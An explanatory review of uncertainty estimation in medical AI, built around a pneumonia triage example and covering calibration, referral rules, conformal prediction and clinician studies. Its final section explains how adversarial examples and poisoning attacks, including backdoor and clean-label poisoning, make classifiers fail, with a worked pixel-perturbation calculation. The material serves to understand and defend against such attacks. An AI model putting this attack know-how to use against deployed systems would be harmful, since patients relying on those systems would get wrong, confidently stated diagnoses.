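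The medical study by Christensen and colleagues is closer to the triage example. Its models outlined nodules on CT scans of the lungs, tumours on MRI scans of the nose and throat, and parts of the optic nerve in photographs of the eye. Four or five specialists marked each image, so the researchers could see where doctors disagreed. They trained 19 combinations of methods for estimating the two uncertainties. The aleatoric estimate should match the doctors' disagreement, and the epistemic estimate should be higher on images from another camera or with added blur or noise.

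For most combinations, the estimate that theory recommends for a task worked better than the other one. Ensembles performed best, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks did remarkably well on every task. However, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were far from cleanly separated. Among methods other than ensembles, success at detecting altered images also depended on how the model represented aleatoric uncertainty, which should have made no difference. In every model designed to estimate both, the epistemic part was on average less than a fifth of the aleatoric part. The total was therefore almost the same as the aleatoric part alone, and multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not help.

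The images were also easier than those hospitals handle. The researchers had cropped them around the area of interest, and most of the alterations were artificial. In the lung scans, doctors disagreed mainly about whether there was a nodule, and much less about its outline. The results are a good reason to prefer an ensemble to methods that need less computation, but they do not establish that a hospital can use the two numbers to tell whether uncertainty comes from the data or from the model.

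### Can the split be exact?

Researchers disagree about what they are estimating, so better estimates would not settle the question. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which argues that the two categories are too limited for chatbots, shows how much the definitions differ. For patient 2, half the members predict 99% and half predict 1%. Epistemic uncertainty is close to its maximum here if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many models remain plausible, because the data have ruled out everything except two opposite answers.

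Because the formula follows the first definition, it gives an odd result if the members' predictions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as they might be when nothing is known. The epistemic part would then be only 0.28 bits, compared with 0.92 for patient 2. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the known faults of mutual information, which does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses the variance of the members' predictions instead. The variance is simpler to calculate but does no better in this example, at 0.24 for patient 2 and 0.08 for the even spread.

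Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data there is. A researcher who takes the straight line as given will call that error irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, while one who is free to change the model will call it epistemic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

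Even with agreed definitions, the model's ignorance affects both estimates. A model trained without children's X-rays has no data on whether they tend to be ambiguous, so its aleatoric estimate for a child is also a guess. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no exact split is possible. This is a strong objection to treating 0.08 and 0.92 as measurements, but a weaker one to using them as a rough guide, since a doctor can still learn something from the models' conflicting predictions.

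#### Ignorance that more data cannot reduce

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the entropy decomposition. A hospital example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose a shadow on a child's X-ray either always means pneumonia or never does, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. All the training X-rays come from adults, and what the shadow means in adults gives no clue about what it means in children.

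The uncertainty about a child with this shadow is 1 bit, and all of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the rule would have no doubt. A single correctly labelled X-ray of a child with the shadow would remove the uncertainty, but a million more X-rays of adults would not reduce it.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. If the training data include a few children, more of the same data will eventually help, but the number of X-rays needed is inversely proportional to the children's share. Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data, but points out that developers usually act on the narrower meaning when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. A hospital should therefore ask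 which patients are missing from its data before it pays for more X-rays.

An ensemble may not reveal the problem. In the example, the best available prediction is 50%. If training leads every member to that prediction, they all agree, and the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when the true values are the reverse. Young proves that this can happen with models trained across many tasks to make the best possible prediction. When models instead fit one dataset perfectly, Young finds that their disagreement reflects how large the developer chose to make the random starting values. The disagreement doesn't measure what is unknown about the patients in either case.

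#### Errors that all the members share

Members can also give the same prediction because they are wrong in the same way. Suppose every member is misspecified because it can only add up separate signs, and they all give a 50% probability of pneumonia for a patient with two faint signs who certainly has it. The figures are the same as for patient 1, so the hospital would order a better image even though it needs a better model.

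Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this effect with artificial data. On one side of their dataset, the true curve is hard to learn and there is almost no noise. An ensemble of neural networks failed to fit the curve there, and its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were high while those of epistemic uncertainty were low. This can happen even with flexible models. The networks could represent the curve, but regularisation had made them too smooth.

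They also point out that existing methods capture only part of the variation between possible models. The members of an ordinary ensemble start from different random values but learn from the same patients. If the hospital had collected X-rays from other patients, all the members might have learned something different, and their disagreement does not reflect this. The researchers conclude that epistemic estimates are fundamentally incomplete, and that only people who fully understand these limits should use them in high-stakes decisions.

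#### Limits in the arithmetic

An ensemble of a given size cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When five members are each completely certain whether a patient is ill, the aleatoric part is zero. The epistemic part can then only be 0 bits if they all agree, 0.72 bits if one disagrees with the rest, or 0.97 bits if two do.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that for N members these gaps lie where the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for five members. The paper proves the shape of the gaps for two possible answers and supports it with simulations for more than two. When all the members are confident and nearly agree, the epistemic part must be smaller than the aleatoric part. For example, if four members are certain that a patient is healthy and the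 fifth gives a 10% chance of illness, the aleatoric part is 0.09 bits and the epistemic part is 0.05 bits.

This helps explain why epistemic estimates often shrink as models grow. Larger models tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall where the epistemic part has to be small. In tests with networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest, while using more members raised it. The researchers do not claim that arithmetic is the only cause. But a hospital that replaces its model with a larger one should not take a smaller epistemic estimate as proof that the new model has learned more.

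### Better definitions and separate training

One response to these criticisms is to define epistemic uncertainty so that it includes the model's own errors. Wizgall and colleagues propose the extra error that one should expect from the model in use, averaged over all the explanations that the data leave plausible. If errors are squared, it has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible true values + (their mean − the model's prediction)²

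Epistemic uncertainty can be defined here as the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the plausible values, which is large where data are scarce. The second is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the mean of those values, which is large where the model has learned something wrong, even if every member of an ensemble has learned the same thing. For instance, suppose the plausible values for a measurement have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. A model that predicts 10 has an epistemic uncertainty of 4, while one that predicts 13 has 4 + (13 − 10)² = 13.

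This definition answers much of the complaint about shared errors, but it does not give developers a way to detect them, because the plausible true values are known only in artificial datasets. The researchers offer the definition as a standard for judging estimates and do not expect anyone to calculate it for real patients. Their results support the critics, since every method they tested tracked the variance more closely than the full quantity and so largely missed the second part.

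Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from the decision someone has to make and the loss from a mistake. They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. In their analysis, the information-theoretic measures can be useful for choosing which data to collect next even when they are poor estimates of what people take them to measure. This seems the most sensible reading of the entropy formula. A hospital could have radiologists label the X-rays with the highest epistemic estimates first and see whether the model improves, without assuming that the estimates are correct.

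Another response is to train the two estimates separately. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, point out that a prediction of 50% can come from an ambiguous case or from the model's ignorance, and no formula applied to the prediction alone can distinguish the two. They gave a text classifier two additional outputs with separate parameters. One learned to predict how much human annotators disagree, and the other learned to predict the size of the model's error.

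On five collections of text, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of the drop came from a penalty that directly discourages correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on one of the collections, a set of restaurant reviews, was still low at 0.12 to 0.23.

A meaningless estimate can easily achieve low correlation, so it matters more whether each output tracks what it should. The aleatoric output tracked ambiguity much better than the standard methods did. Even on the two collections of questions where the measure of ambiguity came from a separate body of text, its correlation with ambiguity was 0.42 and 0.45, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for standard methods. The epistemic output showed a smaller gain, with a correlation with the model's errors of 0.33 to 0.38, compared with 0.22 to 0.31 for standard methods.

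An epistemic output trained on the model's errors will also reflect some aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model is wrong half the time about a case that is truly 50–50.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the two estimates to sort 500 questions into four groups. The system would accept its answer if both estimates were low, flag the need for more training data if only the epistemic one was high, send the question to a person if only the aleatoric one was high, and decline to answer if both were high. A standard method put 79% of the questions in the first or last group because its estimates rose and fell together. The new method divided the questions about equally among the four groups. But the answers it sent to a person were the most accurate, with 83% correct compared with 76% of those it accepted, so a hospital using these rules could have doctors checking the most accurate answers.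 The researchers consider this result consistent with questions that are ambiguous but predictable.

Separate training also needs suitable labels. The triage model would need images read by several radiologists to learn how ambiguous X-rays are, but most collections have only one label per image. Paying for extra readings may be worthwhile for a sample of difficult cases, since disagreement between radiologists is direct evidence of ambiguity and does not depend on the model being right.

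### Language models that can ask

Whether anyone can reduce an uncertainty depends partly on what the system can do. A model that only reads X-rays cannot find out how long a patient has had a fever, but a chatbot can ask. Kirchhof and colleagues use such conversations to show how the same uncertainty can switch between aleatoric and epistemic. At any moment, the chatbot has only the words typed so far, and no amount of training would reveal what the user left out, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. Yet a follow-up question may remove it, which makes it reducible and therefore epistemic by the usual definition. If the chatbot stops asking, the uncertainty can count as aleatoric again.

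Missing information is common. Research has found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not say which country they mean. But a chatbot that asks about every missing detail will soon annoy the user, so it has to determine which details matter.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) measures ambiguity by generating several clarified versions of a question and comparing the model's answers to them. Disagreement between the answers counts as aleatoric uncertainty because the method varies the question. An ensemble varies the model instead, so disagreement between its members counts as epistemic uncertainty.

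A question can also be more ambiguous than a particular model can recognise. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one, but a model may know only one of these answers. The researchers use "world ambiguity" for the full range of valid answers and "model ambiguity" for the part that the model can supply.

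One method for estimating model ambiguity starts by having the model list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model clarifies the question so that only that answer would be correct, then answers the clarified version several times. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably repeats it. If no answers remain, the system should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask the user what they meant.

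In tests with four models, the largest of them GPT-5.5, this procedure was better overall than the alternatives at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. Only telling the models to follow the same rule brought little consistent improvement. Tang and colleagues also cite research in which models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked directly, but in ordinary use answered it without asking for clarification.

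The rule is risky where a wrong answer can do harm. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a medicine and the model can supply only the adult dose. The system gives that dose because it is the only answer available, although it should first ask who the medicine is for. The researchers acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model can recognise but cannot answer. They also note that a model may consistently give a false answer. For medical advice, it would be safer to ask whenever the model recognises a second meaning, even if it can answer only one.

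## How can a system act on its own uncertainty?

An uncertain chatbot can ask its user a question, while a model that reads X-rays can pass the case to a doctor or list every diagnosis it cannot rule out. Passing on the right cases requires accurate estimates of the chance of error. Suppose a hospital wants a doctor to see every case with more than a 10% chance of error. If the model estimates a 5% chance for a group of cases but is wrong in 15% of them, it will keep cases it should have passed on.

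### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. Their last step rescales the outputs to lie between 0 and 1, but this does not ensure that the outputs are calibrated (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*).

To check calibration, developers sort held-out cases into bins by stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of patients who are ill. A plot of the two is called a reliability curve. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns it into one number:

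ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed_b − stated_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose the model in the triage example gives a 50% chance of pneumonia to every patient with an alarm and 3% to everyone else. Half of the 1,920 patients with an alarm are ill, as are 240 of the other 8,080 (3.0%), so the ECE is practically zero. It would also be zero for a program that gave all 10,000 patients the average risk of 12%, which would not help identify the ill patients. The two differ in their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Lower is better, and the model scores 0.071, compared with 0.106 for the constant 12%.

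A model that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for each group. Among patients without an alarm, 2.4% are ill in group A and 5.9% in group B. The stated 3% is slightly too high for group A, the larger group, and about half the true figure for group B, and the two errors cancel out. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that calibrate a model for many overlapping groups at once, but these often need more data than developers have. A dataset shift can also spoil calibration, as the falling base rate in group A did earlier.

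The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Developers divide the network's raw scores by a number T, chosen on held-out cases, before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers, a T of 2 replaces the odds by their square root, so 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (7 to 1). Some models need a much larger T. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) used 16.5 for the language model GPT-4.1 in a puzzle task, which with two answers would turn 98% into 56%.

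Temperature scaling, like the earlier correction for a changed base rate, does not make a yes-or-no model better at separating the ill from the healthy. A single T also cannot correct opposite errors in two groups. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt et al., 2026) describes temperature scaling as only a partial remedy for models trained on the limited and unbalanced data common in medical imaging.

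### When to refer a case

Once the probabilities are calibrated, it is simple to calculate when to refer a case to a doctor. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 10 units and a doctor's review as a loss of 1. If the chance of error is e, the average loss from letting the system decide is 10·e, so it should refer the case whenever e is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a review divided by the loss from an error.

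In the triage example, the chance of error is 50% for patients with an alarm and 3% for the rest. Under the rule, a radiologist therefore reads the X-rays with an alarm, and the system decides the others.

| Policy (invented counts) | Errors | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides every case | 1,200 | 0 | 12,000 |
| A radiologist reads every X-ray | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A radiologist reads only those with an alarm | 240 | 1,920 | 4,320 |

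The last policy has by far the lowest total loss, but all 240 of its errors are missed cases of pneumonia, and 10 units may be too low a loss to assign to each. At 50 units, the threshold would be 2%. Even patients in group A without an alarm have a higher risk than that, so a radiologist should read every X-ray.

The table also assumes that radiologists never make mistakes. If they were wrong about 5% of the referred cases, a review would cost 1.5 units and the threshold would rise to 15%. Radiologists may also misread an ambiguous X-ray, which makes referring it less useful.

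An uncertain system cannot always stop and wait for a person. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* gives the example of a robot arm that works beside people and must first move to a safe position. The paper also warns against using distance from the decision boundary, a common measure of uncertainty. Where training data are scarce, that boundary's position is largely arbitrary, so an input can lie far from it and still get a wrong answer.

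To choose how many cases to refer, developers can sort them from most to least certain and plot how the error rate among decided cases changes with the share decided. In the triage example, the error rate rises from 3% when the system decides only the 81% of cases without an alarm to 12% when it decides all of them. If its uncertainty estimates were unrelated to its errors, the curve would be flat at 12%, and referring cases would prevent errors only in proportion to the number referred.

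In Dutch breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Verboom and colleagues let an AI model decide alone when it was confident and left the other mammograms to the two radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that they tested this on 41,469 examinations from 2003 to 2018, which included 366 cancers. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, and the rates of cancer detection and recall stayed close to those of ordinary double reading, according to *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. Because the study used old records, it could not show how radiologists would read a mammogram if they knew the AI had been unsure about it. In RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Verboom says a prospective trial would be the ideal next step.

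### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how often a system is wrong without relying on the model's probabilities being calibrated. It outputs a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The common version, split conformal prediction, might use 999 labelled cases that played no part in training:

1. For each case, calculate a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
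2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score of each possible answer and output every answer whose score is no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 80% chance of pneumonia gets the single answer "pneumonia". A patient with a 50% chance gets both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", which the hospital can treat as a referral. If the limit were 0.4, an answer would need a probability of at least 60%, so the second patient's set would be empty.

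The method works because, if the new patient's case is like the 999 earlier ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 900 and not exceeding the limit. For n earlier cases and a tolerated error rate α, the limit is the earlier score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

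This guarantee holds for any model, although a poor one will produce large sets that are of little use to the doctor. It assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that this is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. A dataset shift will still usually violate it. Hullman and colleagues list variants that reweight the old cases or adjust the limit as errors come in. Adjusting the limit requires correct labels soon after each decision, which hospitals often lack.

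The 90% is also an average over all patients. In the triage example, the sets could contain the correct answer for 7,400 of the 8,000 patients in group A (92.5%) and 1,600 of the 2,000 in group B (80%). The guarantee holds because the total is 9,000 of 10,000, but a patient in group B is 2.7 times as likely as one in group A to get a set without the correct answer. The guarantee would hold even if the sets were correct for all 8,800 healthy patients and only 200 of the 1,200 ill ones.

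A hospital can reduce the first problem by calculating a separate limit for each group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* cites work on skin images in which separate limits kept coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct answer) at the intended level across demographic groups. But each group then needs enough cases, and 999 randomly chosen patients would include only about 200 from group B. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without assumptions about the data. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless describe the sets as "personalized".

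The guarantee holds however few cases a hospital uses to set the limit. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few. With nine cases, for example, the limit is the largest score. If many hospitals each used nine cases, their coverage would average 90%, but about 13% of them would have a true coverage below 80%. With 999 cases, a hospital's true coverage would nearly always be within three percentage points of 90%.

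Rare but severe errors require even more data. Even if a system makes no errors, it takes 299 cases to establish with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, and more if the hospital tests several claims at once. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a conformal method that certifies a limit on severe errors only when there is enough evidence. The method could certify a 5% limit for collections of COVID-19 and skin images, but it could not certify a 1% limit in any of the three settings because there were too few severe cases. Refusing to certify is the right response here, because the hospital then knows to collect more cases before it relies on the system.

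In interviews cited by Hullman and colleagues, clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. But a set does not show which of its members is most likely, so a doctor cannot weigh consequences against probabilities as in the referral rule.

### Do clinicians decide better?

The referral rule assumes that a doctor who receives a doubtful case will judge it as well as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians diagnosed whether patients' acute respiratory failure resulted from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with AI predictions for each disease. The researchers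 selected 28 mostly wrong predictions and randomly assigned clinicians to see either these or a message that the model deferred to them.

| Results where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarm rate | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy. However, clinicians missed more diseases than they had without AI. That increase could be due to chance, but the increase in untreated diseases was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. This is a serious problem for a hospital that refers cases specifically to avoid missed diseases.

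The experiment also tested referral under more favorable conditions than a real hospital would provide. Because the researchers chose which predictions to withhold, almost all the withheld predictions were wrong. A real uncertainty estimate would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

Other researchers have shown professionals the system's uncertainty instead of withholding the prediction. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists, who checked whether photographs of pills matched the prescription. Each checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with AI advice that was right 79% of the time. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of the AI's probabilities. Those who saw the histogram were right in 93.1% of cases, compared with 94.2% for those who saw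 only the advice and 91.3% for pharmacists without AI.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that the histogram protected against bad advice. When the AI approved a wrong drug, 83.3% of decisions were correct with the histogram and 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference is between 25 and 23 correct decisions. Better evidence comes from the 22 wrong drugs that the AI correctly rejected. Pharmacists with the histogram followed that advice 96.1% of the time, and those without it did so 91.8% of the time.

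The histogram seems to have made pharmacists more cautious. Per 100 prescriptions, they let through about 1.2 wrong drugs instead of 2.3, but needlessly rejected 5.7 correct ones instead of 3.5. If a wrong drug counts as 10 units of harm and a needless rejection as 1, the histogram reduces the total from 26 to 18, although it lowers accuracy. That advantage could disappear in a real pharmacy, because 24% of the prescriptions in the experiment were wrong, and needless rejections matter more where mistakes are much rarer.

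A larger experiment found no average benefit from showing probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Its probabilities improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. Ideally, a radiologist would give an uninformative probability little weight and so lose nothing by seeing it. The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

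### Too much reliance and too little

People can follow a wrong answer despite a warning. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's blood cell classifications with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. However, some of these wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the experts may have used the scores as intended and been misled by poor estimates.

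People also ignore good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer. Explanations of the AI's answers made participants more confident but no more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about Kirchhof and colleagues' suggestion that language models should explain in words why they are uncertain. Such explanations could help if they identify missing information, but researchers should test whether they improve decisions.

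Users' trust is a poor measure of whether showing uncertainty helps them catch an AI's errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the review time from 45 to 39 seconds, but neither figure measures whether they caught more errors. A trial described in UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* is more informative because half of the AI predictions that each clinician sees are deliberately misleading. It compares single estimates with estimates that include a 95% interval.

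One reply to this evidence is that people need practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident. The paper suggests that calibration may therefore matter less than designers assume. This is plausible where people soon find out whether they were right. But a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient who went home, and would have to relearn how to correct for the AI after every update or dataset shift.

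Another approach is to simplify the uncertainty signal. Hauke and colleagues passed a chest X-ray model's results to an AI agent, which either committed to a finding or asked for further checks. They estimated the model's uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout. When the agent received the raw numbers, it committed to a wrong answer on 8.5% of the model's most uncertain findings. When it received only a yes-or-no warning calculated from those numbers, the figure fell to 2.7%, partly because the agent asked for checks on 84% of those findings instead of 66%. The experiment involved no doctors, so it does not show whether they would respond the same way.

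*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which members of the public judged whether statements were true. When people made every decision, seeing the AI's probability that a statement was true improved their accuracy, and a signal with only three levels worked about as well as the exact figure. But people still gave too little weight to confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases added almost nothing.

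The radiology experiment led to a similar recommendation, with most cases going either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. How many cases should go to people depends on the AI. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy still referred some statements to people, but it was negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. In the radiology experiment, which used an image-based AI from 2019, radiologists could still contribute. Their diagnoses improved when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

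## Why can manipulated data make a model fail?

Referring uncertain cases to a radiologist is little help if someone has altered an X-ray so that the model is both wrong and confident. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits in a way that left them readable to people. A neural network that misread about 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

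### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of such attacks, and the current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). For models that make predictions, such as one that reads X-rays, they divide attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack comes after training and relies on adversarial examples. A poisoning attack comes during training and corrupts the data or the model itself. (Privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from a model, do not make it fail.)

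| Attack | What the attacker changes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input in use | A wrong answer about that input |
| Availability poisoning | Training data | A model too poor for anyone to use |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Wrong answers about a few chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data and later inputs | Wrong answers whenever a trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters | Any of the three kinds of damage above that poisoned data can do |

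Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because the usual performance measures fall sharply. A narrower attack may leave them unchanged. Suppose poisoned records train the model in the triage example never to raise an alarm for anyone in group B. The model then misses all 400 ill patients in that group instead of 80, but it also stops raising the group's 320 false alarms, so overall accuracy stays at 88%. The hospital would notice the attack only if it measured detection separately for each group or investigated why group B's alarms had stopped.

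Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including its parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but developers test against this case because it is the worst. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. Black-box access is often enough to fool a model. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build a substitute model and find adversarial examples that fool it, many of which will fool the real model too. Keeping a model's design secret therefore gives limited protection.

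Careful labelling does not fully protect a model from manipulated data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the images and leaves the labelling to others. A hospital whose own radiologists label every training image can therefore still be vulnerable if some of the images come from outside.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a very simple model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

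score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b

For an X-ray, each x is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, each w is that pixel's weight, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

Suppose an X-ray has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the patient's score is 0.5, which means a 62% probability of pneumonia. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by

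10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score is now −0.5 and the probability is 38%. If the alarm threshold is 50%, the model no longer raises an alarm. Yet no pixel has changed by more than two or three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, and a radiologist is unlikely to see such a small change.

Random noise of the same size does far less than an adversarial change. If each pixel becomes 0.01 brighter or darker at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01 instead of 1.0. A model can therefore cope well with noisy images and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, and the networks still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

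In general, the attacker can move the score by ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change to any pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. If m stays the same, an image with more pixels is easier to attack, even though each change is just as hard to see.

### Four explanations

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. Developers favour nearly linear components because networks made from them are easier to train. The explanation also led to a fast method for finding adversarial examples, which worked on several kinds of network.

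Later work counts against this linear explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points to experiments in which linear models were not always vulnerable. Under the formula, if a model gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.1 and ignores the other 9,900, the same attack moves the score by only 0.1, and the probability falls from 62% to 60%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly by measuring how networks behave close to a given input. Even there, they were far from linear, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear example still proves that many tiny changes can be enough to fool a model, but it poorly describes what happens inside a neural network.

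A second explanation is geometrical. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial dataset with many dimensions. It proves that, for any model, the error rate on this dataset limits how far the average input can be from the nearest error. Even a model that rarely errs has errors close to most inputs, which an attacker can search for. On this dataset, a model can become less vulnerable only by making fewer ordinary errors. Whether X-rays have a similar geometry is an open question.

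Too little training data could also make a model vulnerable. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 pixels are informative, but chance patterns in a small training set give the other 9,900 positive and negative weights with an average size of 0.005. On ordinary X-rays, the effects of these weights mostly cancel out, so a test would hardly reveal them. An attacker can make them add up by changing each of these pixels by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 9,900 × 0.005 × 0.01, or about 0.5, which is enough to take the probability from 62% to 50%. More data would help, since four times as many X-rays would roughly halve the accidental weights.

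Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the patterns that attackers exploit are no accident. In their view, images contain patterns that people do not see but that really do help to predict the answer. They write y for the correct answer (1 or −1) and f(x) for the strength of a pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if

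average of y·f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful pattern, robust or not. A model that relies on useful patterns that are not robust will be accurate until somebody reverses them.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment with mislabelled photographs. A picture of a dog, for example, was altered very slightly so that an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and was then labelled "cat". To a person, every label in the training set looked wrong. Yet a new model trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered photographs. Since the visible content did not match the labels, the model must have learned from the slight alterations. These must contain real information about cats, because chance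 patterns in a small dataset would not have helped the model with new photographs. The result also suggests why one adversarial example often fools several models, because models trained separately are likely to learn the same patterns.

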